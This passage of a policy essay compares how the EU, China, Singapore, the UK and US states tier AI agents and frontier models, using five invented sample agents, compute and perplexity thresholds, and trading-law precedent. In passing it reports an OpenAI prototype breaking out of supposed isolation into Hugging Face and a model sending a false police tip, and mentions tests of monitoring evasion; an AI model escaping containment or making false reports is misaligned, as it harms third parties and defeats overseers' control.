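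Hacker and Holweg (2026) are more willing to build on existing law. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, they argue that agents belong under the Act's rules for AI systems, where the intended purpose determines the risk class, and that oversight should focus on the software that coordinates several agents. They present their proposals as a way to keep agents subject to human accountability and "existing legal standards".

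Their proposals for contract law, however, depend on what an agent does. They suggest a "traffic light" scheme that authorizes tasks according to their operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. They see potential danger in an agent's access to other systems, including the ability to make financial transactions or interfere with an electricity grid. They are more comfortable with the Act than Gardhouse and colleagues are, but they do not rely on intended purpose alone to control what agents do.

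### The five sample agents under the Act

The table assumes that each provider's materials match the short description of the agent.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | No | Shopping is not a listed use |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | No | Coding is not a listed use |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | Almost certainly | Emergency triage is a listed use |
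| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | Depends on the provider's materials | A broad description may include listed uses |
| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | No | Neither coding nor database work is a listed use |

C changes nothing outside itself, but Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. If C counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk under the product route instead. The nurse's final say does not change C's classification. C is also unlikely to be exempt, because it makes a recommendation about a particular patient and probably profiles that patient by evaluating their health. An agent that only displayed patients' locations and temperatures, without suggesting whom to treat first, could be exempt. The distinction depends on how much C's advice may influence the nurse.

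E can destroy a company's records and still fall outside the high-risk tier, even if the company is important. The critical infrastructure category covers only safety components, which the European Commission limits to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, in organizations that a member state has formally identified as critical. In a cloud company's data center, an AI system that controls the fire alarms could be high-risk. E would not be, even with the power to erase every customer's files, because losing the files could do enormous damage but not the kind of physical harm that a safety component prevents.

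D's web forms made it hard to classify under the functional test, but they matter much less under the Act than its brochure, so a change in marketing could move the same program into or out of the high-risk tier. D is not high-risk if its provider sells it for market research and consistently excludes other uses. If the provider instead sells it as an agent that can investigate anything or anyone, an official could reasonably conclude that its purpose includes checking job applicants.

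For the other four agents, the Act reverses every result of the functional test and covers only C. If only C and E are dangerous enough for heavy duties, the Act classifies three of the four correctly and the functional test only one. Combining the tests is not simple, because a law that covered agents meeting either test would cover all four, including the harmless A and B, and a law that required both would cover none. The five agents are invented, so they cannot show which test would do better in practice.

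## China and Singapore: tiering by setting and potential impact

The EU defines high-risk settings in advance through a list of uses. China and Singapore also consider an agent's setting and how much damage it could do there, but they leave more of the classification to later decisions. In China, officials will draw most of the boundaries, while Singapore asks each organization that deploys an agent to judge the risk itself. Both countries also classify an agent's individual actions, so one agent can face different controls for different actions.

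### Two kinds of setting and three classes of decision

On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission), and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Much of the document promotes agents, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document encourages 19 typical uses. Tiering takes up one paragraph, point 11 in the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

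Point 11 bases the tiers on application scenario and potential impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide which uses to permit, and they apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as office work and daily entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

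This is still an open standard, because point 11 does not name the sensitive sectors or explain how to measure potential impact. The authorities could turn it into a bright line by publishing a list of sectors and permitted uses. Another paragraph supports mandatory standards for health care, transportation, media and public security, so they would probably be on the list. Even then, an agent that drafts letters in a hospital would belong to both health care and office work. A provider could also sell a loan-assessment agent to banks as office software. Point 11 has no counterpart to the European Commission's draft rule that officials should look at all of a provider's marketing.

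Entertainment is an odd example of a lower-risk field. The Opinions themselves warn about addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly, and an agent that poses as a teenager's friend could cause both. Sorting by field alone would put this agent in the lighter tier, so officials would need the second criterion, potential impact, to move it up.

Point 6 divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those that the agent may make alone. A shopping agent might leave credit applications to the user, ask before paying, and compare prices on its own. The agent must stay within its authorization, and the user keeps the right to know about its autonomous decisions and have the final say over them.

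These classes could become something close to a functional test if someone wrote a list of actions for each. Geopolitechs gives examples of actions the lists would have to cover, such as placing orders, making payments, deleting files, emailing customers and submitting government forms. The Opinions don't say who should write the lists. Regulators are the natural choice in sensitive sectors, where they already decide which uses to permit. For office software, the provider would probably set the list through default settings, which users could then change.

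The user's final say has little effect once an agent has sent an email that nobody can take back, so whoever writes the lists will have to consider which actions people can undo. Point 6 does not mention this factor.

### Whether the Opinions bind

The official accounts do not support the claim in some commentaries that the Opinions became enforceable on July 15, 2026. Xinhua's report on the Chinese government's website calls them "guidelines" and gives no effective date or penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out "AI+", the State Council's 2025 policy of spreading AI through the economy. The policy's targets include an adoption rate above 70 percent for agents and similar applications by 2027.

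A different document, the Interim Measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, took effect on July 15, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). *China's new AI rules*, by the lawyer Zhao, groups the Opinions with these measures and a set of ethics rules as July 2026 developments, and such commentaries may have spread the wrong date for the Opinions. Emotional dependence is one of the dangers that prompted the Interim Measures, so they also partly fill the gap left by treating entertainment as low-risk.

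The Opinions therefore guide officials and probably create no new duties for providers. Point 11 tells the authorities to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards, so a provider's duties would come from those. A company that sells medical agents in China would still be unwise to ignore the document, because regulators are likely to follow it. Parts of it may also become law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

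The Opinions call for a system of technical standards covering security, quality, certification and other subjects. The standards they single out for wider use are for the Agent Interconnection Protocol, which connects agents to each other. These standards can make agents compatible but do not determine an agent's tier. A proposal for registration platforms is more relevant to tiering, because each agent would have a digital identity and a declaration of its capabilities. These could supply the facts for a functional test, much as the form in GovTech's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework does.

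### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, first issued its framework for agents in January 2026. It published version 1.5 on May 20 and updated that on June 5. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It treats risk as a function of how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and lists five factors for each:

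- **Impact:** how much error the field of use tolerates, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether people can reverse them.
- **Likelihood:** the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside provider, and the complexity of the whole system.

Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent that can send data out can do more damage, and one that reads the open web is easier to attack. Scope covers whether the agent can only read or can also write, and whether it has a few fixed tools or a browser that can operate almost anything. Reversibility is partly a legal matter, because an agent that agrees to a sale creates an obligation to someone else, while a technician may be able to restore a database it altered.

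IMDA's method counts autonomy only towards likelihood. An agent that chooses every step makes more unpredictable mistakes, but how much harm a mistake can do depends on what the agent can access. IMDA's method therefore doesn't overrate the risk of an unattended agent whose only tool is a calculator, whereas tiering by autonomy level does.

IMDA sets no scores, weights or thresholds. A deployer is supposed to weigh the factors in roughly this way:

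1. Assess the risk of the proposed use and compare it with the benefits. Some tasks are better suited to ordinary software that follows fixed steps.
2. Reduce the risk by limiting the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan. IMDA prefers controls that make an action impossible to instructions that tell the agent not to take it.
3. Require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and check that the approvers are still paying attention, for example by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond.
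4. Decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Two hospitals could follow all four steps with the same agent and reach opposite conclusions, and both would have complied. The framework gives no method for comparing an agent that makes rare but irreversible errors with one that makes frequent but harmless ones. That is acceptable in voluntary guidance, but as with the ratings in GovTech's framework, a regulator would have to set the thresholds before legal duties could depend on the answers.

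### Sorting IT requests at Dayos

A case study that IMDA added in May shows how a company can turn this kind of judgment into fixed tiers. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads each internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

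| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting links between systems, diagnosing failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | Nothing |

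Dayos judged each type of request once and now applies the results as rules, so it has to carefully assess perhaps a few dozen types instead of thousands of requests. This also avoids assigning the whole agent to a single tier. A test of whether the agent can change anything outside itself would do that because of the password resets, even though the agent never handles the most dangerous tenth of the work.

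The boundaries between the tiers are still unclear. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, but granting someone access often means changing their permissions. The agent also has to judge how urgent and complex each request is, so it could misjudge one and treat it too lightly.

Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent first reset it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read before then. A reviewer checks only a sample of Tier 1 actions in biweekly audits, so such a mistake might go unnoticed for some time. IMDA reports that the change saved $121,000 a year in license fees but gives no error rate. Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, which gives it a reason to present the results favorably.

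### A checkpoint before each financial action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, helped develop a method that sorts actions one at a time. On July 3, 2026, it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of banks and financial technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for instance by making payments, placing trading orders, approving credit or settling insurance claims.

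SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its parts, which would work as follows for a hypothetical agent that wants to pay $40,000 to a new supplier:

1. A structured record, the "governance envelope", states what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
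2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register.
3. It retrieves the relevant controls from the institution's own rulebook, which draws on the law, company policy, product rules and the customer's instructions. Suppose that one control requires human approval for any first payment above $25,000.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the proposal with the controls. It can deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it. Here it escalates the payment to a person.
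5. A log records the decision. The system can add entries to the log but not change old ones, and any tampering would show.

The same agent could pay a familiar supplier $40 without asking anyone. SAFR therefore doesn't have to classify the whole agent as dangerous or safe, and a change in the agent's permissions matters less because the check is repeated before every action. Many of the controls are likely to be bright-line rules, since software has to apply them at high speed. But each institution sets its own, so a bank could require approval only above $25 million, and its checkpoint would work but rarely stop anything.

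According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. But Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* notes that earlier voluntary guidance from MAS came to shape its supervision, and that SAFR may do the same. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tested SAFR in payments, wealth management and work with clients, but gives no results.

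The checkpoint works best for a bank's own agents. If a customer gives an outside agent their password, the bank may see only the customer logging in and not know an agent is involved. Goh (2026) reports in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned consumers in November not to share their login details with agents because safeguards were still too weak. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check an outside agent's identity and authority.

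### Classification, checks and errors

The table compares the three approaches, with China's two kinds of setting on separate rows.

| Approach | Who classifies | Who checks | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: sensitive sectors | Cyberspace authorities and other regulators | The same authorities, through filing and testing | The authorities can use recalls |
| China: office work and entertainment | Mostly the firm | Platforms and industry bodies, with some reporting | Mainly platform rules and existing law |
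| IMDA's framework | The deployer | The deployer, through testing, monitoring and audits | The deployer remains accountable and should reassess the risk |
| SAFR | The financial institution, action by action | Its software, with people for escalated actions | The log helps the institution to investigate and repair the damage |

China's heavier tier is the only entry in the table where someone outside the firm decides the classification. But a recall suits a faulty agent less well than a faulty car, because it does not restore deleted records or return a payment. It can only take the agent out of use or force the provider to fix it. SAFR's log does not reverse an action either, but it can show which control let the action through, so an institution could tighten that control without withdrawing the agent.

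IMDA also wants deployers to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It says they remain accountable but attaches no penalty to this, so anyone the agent harms would have to rely on ordinary law or a contract.

The five sample agents show how much the Chinese tiers would depend on the setting. The second column is a prediction because point 11 does not list the sensitive sectors.

| Agent | Likely Chinese tier | Main factors under IMDA's framework |
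|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | Lighter | Uses external systems, but the limit keeps losses small |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | Lighter | High autonomy, but very little impact while the isolation holds |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | Heavier | A field that tolerates little error, and sensitive data |
| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | Depends on what it researches | Untrusted web pages, and submissions that nobody can withdraw |
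| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | Depends on whose database it is | Write access, and deletions that may be permanent |

China would probably treat C much as the EU does, because both look at the medical setting. The EU Act leaves E out of the high-risk tier, and a Chinese official would do the same if the database belonged to a toy shop. If it belonged to a hospital or a power company, the official could put E in the heavier tier, even though E only maintains software. That result is sensible, but E's provider might not know the tier until it knew the customer.

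IMDA's factors distinguish B from E, which a test for running code cannot do, and they also capture the danger of C's bad advice. They work well here partly because the agents' descriptions are short and accurate. A real deployer would have to determine for itself whether B's isolation holds, and no one else would check its answer.

### Existing law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's regulators have so far tried to avoid adding new tiers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), their joint statement of October 30, explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act on behalf of consumers. In April, DRCF (2026) had reported that firms advised the regulators against a yes-or-no "agentic" label and preferred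 duties that depend on function, autonomy and context.

Where the law has no separate tier for agents, firms have none to avoid. If an agent does something the law already regulates, such as handling personal data, the usual duties apply. But one incident can fall under several laws. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could involve all four regulators.

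Responsibility may also be hard to assign. A firm cannot excuse itself by blaming its agent, according to a March DRCF paper summarized in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. But one firm may have supplied the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it, so it may be unclear which must answer for the harm. Ashurst calls this the problem of "many hands". A tiering law would also have to solve it, because someone must register the agent and pay for its testing.

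### Lenient grading and quick revision

Firms have an incentive to grade their own agents leniently, since a higher risk rating means more testing, more approvals and a later launch. The incentive is weaker when the firm itself would bear the damage from a mistake. Most of the damage from an error by the Dayos agent would fall on Dayos, so the company has good reason to be honest about the risk. If a hospital underestimates the danger of Agent C, the patients suffer first. Self-assessment is therefore easier to defend for a company's internal tools than for agents that affect outsiders. China's division between sensitive sectors and office work follows this distinction to some extent, but IMDA leaves the assessment to the deployer in both cases.

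There is some evidence that firms are not always open with regulators. On November 16 the four UK regulators sent ministers a letter about personal agents (DRCF, 2026). The digital government specialist Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". This does not show that anyone graded an agent too leniently. But a regulator that relies on self-assessment needs firms to report bad news, and some of these firms were slow even to discuss their products.

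Supporters of guidance can reply that it adapts faster than a statute. IMDA's record supports this. It published a second version of its guidance four months after the first, using feedback from more than 60 companies and adding two risk factors, system complexity and reliance on outside providers. It added another case study 16 days later. In the same year, the EU fell behind schedule on both its guidelines and its duties for high-risk systems.

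IMDA could add factors this quickly partly because its guidance is voluntary and a higher rating brings no legal duties. If higher ratings did bring such duties, each new factor could move agents into another tier, and firms would want notice, a transition period and perhaps a right of appeal. A company that approved an agent in April also had no duty to reassess it when the two new factors appeared in May.

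Faster revision also does not make the grading stricter, because the same firm still applies the factors. An outside check would do more to make it stricter. A regulator could have someone else repeat a sample of assessments without seeing the firm's answers, then look for firms whose own ratings were regularly lower. With access to a log like SAFR's, an inspector could also see which actions a bank's controls had let through, instead of relying on the bank's description of its safeguards. China's Opinions encourage third-party testing and mutual recognition of the results, which would spare firms from repeating the same tests. But if a firm can choose its tester and every authority must accept the result, the firm may choose the most lenient tester.

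## The training-compute threshold: a numerical line with discretion around it

A fixed number leaves far less to judgment than the risk factors that Singapore asks deployers to weigh. The best-known threshold in AI law is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it to identify the most capable models, on which many agents run. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the tier for such models, and officials can add models below the threshold. A functional test for agents could allow the same discretion.

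### Estimating training compute

A language model contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a common estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

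Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the EU's line of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of California's line of 10²⁶.

The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's line. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the line.

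### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU AI Act has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", separate from its high-risk tier for AI systems. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The voluntary code of practice for these duties also covers agents. Under the code, providers should test how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

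Since "most advanced" is vague, Article 51 adds a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Articles 51 and 52 work as follows:

1. The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
2. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
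3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the tier.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Annex XIII lists criteria the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests and the number of users. The capability criterion includes the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The annex gives the criteria no weights, so designation is an open standard. Tool access is also awkward to assess when designating a model, because another firm often builds the agent and can connect new tools without changing the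 model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. The count includes later fine-tuning. The National Law Review notes that the heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones only have to publish transparency reports. Developers cannot rebut their classification, and officials cannot designate a model below the threshold.

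New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million, even if their own training was far below 10²⁶. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

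### How the number has aged

Perhaps two or three models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when EU negotiators agreed on that threshold in late 2023. By June 2025, the research organization Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The total can only have grown since, so the threshold now covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

The higher American threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the opposite problem because it misses some frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that, often far fewer. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

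Three technical changes have weakened the link between training compute and capability:

- **Efficiency.** Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At eight months, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only about 4.4 × 10²³ three years later.
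- **Distillation.** In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its large R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The small model benefits from the large one's training, but a simple count leaves that training out.
- **Computation after training.** OpenAI's o1, from 2024, gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. This extra computation happens while someone is using the model, so it does not count as training.

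### Avoidance or ordinary technical change

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers may have an incentive to keep their models just below a threshold. They also show how much room there is to choose a favorable way of counting, since a regulator has to decide whether to include things such as failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate the data. The model is above the EU's line if both count and below it if only the training does. A developer that chose the lower figure to stay below the line would be gaming the test, since the model would be the same.

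The evidence for ordinary technical change is much stronger. Efficient training saves money, small models are cheaper to run, and o1 was better at mathematics and programming. Developers would have wanted these benefits even without regulation. No developer is publicly known to have stopped a training run just short of a threshold. An unusual cluster of models slightly below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would suggest avoidance, but developers publish too few exact compute figures to check this reliably.

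Anthropic's conduct is also evidence that it, at least, is not deliberately avoiding the threshold. It disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 were below 10²⁶, and 凤凰网 reports that it has asked since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. But a large company with a safety staff may have little to lose from a threshold that also covers its competitors.

A model that the threshold misses is equally dangerous whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money, but the two cases need different remedies. Clearer counting rules can stop a developer from leaving out operations that should count, but they don't help when a model actually took fewer operations to train.

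### A cheap first filter

The best defense of a compute threshold is that it is only used to select models for a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for the chips and electricity anyway. An auditor can compare the estimate with purchase records. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws routinely use proxies, and they wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a better proxy among the properties of models. As the threshold ages, the cost of errors in the earlier cost model rises, but an inexpensive way to release harmless models from further review can keep that cost down.

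The number also needs regular revision. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Drafters of a test for agents could use the same three criteria.

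A law can set a precise threshold without setting precise duties. Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to begin with principles and add rules as practice matures, partly because the risks are still poorly understood and regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than prescribing them. They also think the right amount of detail varies between requirements. SB 53 fits this advice quite well. It uses a number to determine who is covered but, according to a California State Assembly analysis, sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, which could include firmer rules.

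### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the threshold for models with one for companies, based, for instance, on a developer's annual spending on AI research or computing. Training one model more efficiently would not take a company out of the tier. The law could also cover activities not tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by employees.

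SB 53 has a $500 million test for company revenue, but it still covers a company only if it has trained or begun to train a model above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any training run that large. A new company that did so would never enter the tier, whatever its revenue.

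A company-level test would have suited the false police tip and the Hugging Face intrusion, which both began inside large AI developers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan intend theirs only for the most advanced developers, which they estimate at five to ten firms in the United States. Thousands of other firms build agents on those developers' models. A spending threshold would miss a small company that sells a triage agent to hospitals, so the threshold can supplement a test for agents but not replace it.

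### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on a different number, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

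Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that perplexity could help compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity sums up a model's broad ability in one number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Unlike training compute, it also reflects efficiency improvements.

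Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the measure on November 30 in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

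Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is a useful research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
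|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If OpenAI had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网, a developer could make the loss look worse by changing the last phase of training or adding a second training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a bad score would lose the developer almost no business. To look weaker on tests of the finished model, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could detect more easily.

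His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to misbehave. Some evidence suggests they could make considerable progress this way. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. A limit might therefore slow progress by half at most, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

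Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that his proposal also includes independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal work. This combination would be harder to game than one number, but it is closer to an open standard because somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

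Compute and loss are not enough to sort agents into oversight tiers, because they describe the model but not its tools or permissions. For example, the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of Anthropic's small, cheap ones.

### A presumption for agents

The EU's presumption and designation power would work better for agents if they started from a functional test. An agent that can buy things or run code would enter the upper tier automatically. Its provider could present evidence that the likely damage is small, but the agent would stay in the tier until the regulator agreed. Officials could also designate an agent that didn't meet the test, using published criteria such as where it is used, whether people can undo its actions, and who relies on its advice.

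| Agent | Result of the functional test | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| A: shopping agent with a $50 limit | In | Leaves if the provider shows that nobody can get around the limit |
| B: coding agent confined to an isolated test environment | In | Leaves if outside testers cannot break the isolation |
| C: read-only agent that advises on emergency patient triage | Out | Officials designate it because nurses rely on its advice |
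| D: research agent that can browse and submit web forms | Unclear | Enters unless the provider shows that it cannot make purchases or run code |
| E: coding agent with write access to a live database | In | Stays, because a mistake could destroy records |

D shows why the burden of proof should fall on the provider, which knows far more than an official about what the browser can do. B's provider should have to offer more than a description of its safeguards, since OpenAI's prototype was also supposed to be isolated before it broke into Hugging Face.

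The main difficulty is the number of agents. Few companies can afford to train a model near the EU's compute threshold, but many thousands can connect an agent to a payment service. If 10,000 agents met the functional test, a fifth of their providers contested the result, and each case took ten hours, the regulator would need about 12 full-time officials for these cases alone. It could reduce the work by ruling on whole classes, such as shopping agents whose payment service enforces a low limit on total spending.

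An exemption would also have to end when the facts behind it changed. A model's training compute is largely fixed by release, but a user can raise an agent's spending limit in seconds. The regulator could tie each exemption to specific permissions and require a new decision before the provider or user expands them.

Designation has a different weakness, because officials may not know an agent like C exists. Its provider has no reason to notify them if the agent fails the functional test. Officials would need another source of information, such as a light registration duty for all agents or reports from hospital staff. If they published their reasons for designating C, providers of similar agents would have a much better idea of whether theirs would be designated too.

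## Algorithmic trading: regulating software that executes transactions

Officials struggle to designate an AI agent they have never heard of. Financial regulators seldom have this problem with trading software, because its orders have to pass through an exchange. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The law on algorithmic trading is the closest precedent for a functional test based on executing transactions. The United States drafted such a test, added a numerical threshold, and then dropped both in favor of open principles, while the European Union kept its bright-line rules.

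The American effort followed two accidents. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, the prices of many US shares and stock index futures plunged and recovered very quickly. In 2012, a coding error in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm more than $460 million.

### Who would have had to register

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises American exchanges for futures, contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. It proposed its first plan for automated traders in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT. Brokers and others who handle customers' money or orders already had to register with the CFTC, but many firms that traded only with their own money did not. The plan would have required these firms to register if they used algorithmic trading and had direct electronic access to an exchange.

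Registration would have required the firm to check its orders automatically before they reached the exchange, test and monitor its software, keep records and report to exchanges every year. Firms that were already registered and used algorithmic trading would have had the same duties.

The definition of algorithmic trading was broad enough to include programs that only choose where to send an order, because the CFTC thought they could disrupt a market as badly as other automated systems. The condition about direct electronic access was supposed to narrow the group. An order met this condition if it reached the exchange without first being "routed through" a member of the clearinghouse, the body that guarantees the trades.

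These words proved hard to apply. Many orders pass through software that a broker adjusts but another company owns, and it was unclear whether those orders counted as routed through the broker. One commenter thought the definition would cover nobody, while the exchange operator ICE warned that a broad reading would cover the vast majority of market participants. Although the test had a yes-or-no answer, it was far from transparent in Diver's sense.

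The CFTC expected the plan to cover at most 420 firms, about 100 of them newly registered. The Managed Funds Association, a trade group, replied that if even half of the registered fund operators and trading advisors used such software, those firms alone would number at least 1,270.

### A threshold of 20,000 contracts a day

The CFTC's revised *Regulation Automated Trading*, published in November 2016, added a size test. It would cover a firm only if the firm traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over a half-year, counting every product on every American futures exchange. A new firm that crossed this threshold would have 30 days to register and 90 to comply, and a covered firm could leave after staying below it for two consecutive half-years.

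The revision also redefined direct electronic access to include every electronic order except those that a broker received from an unaffiliated person, orally or in writing, and then sent on. The CFTC avoided naming particular types of connection because a list would go out of date. The new definition was clearer but hardly narrowed the group it covered, so the CFTC had to rely on the threshold for that.

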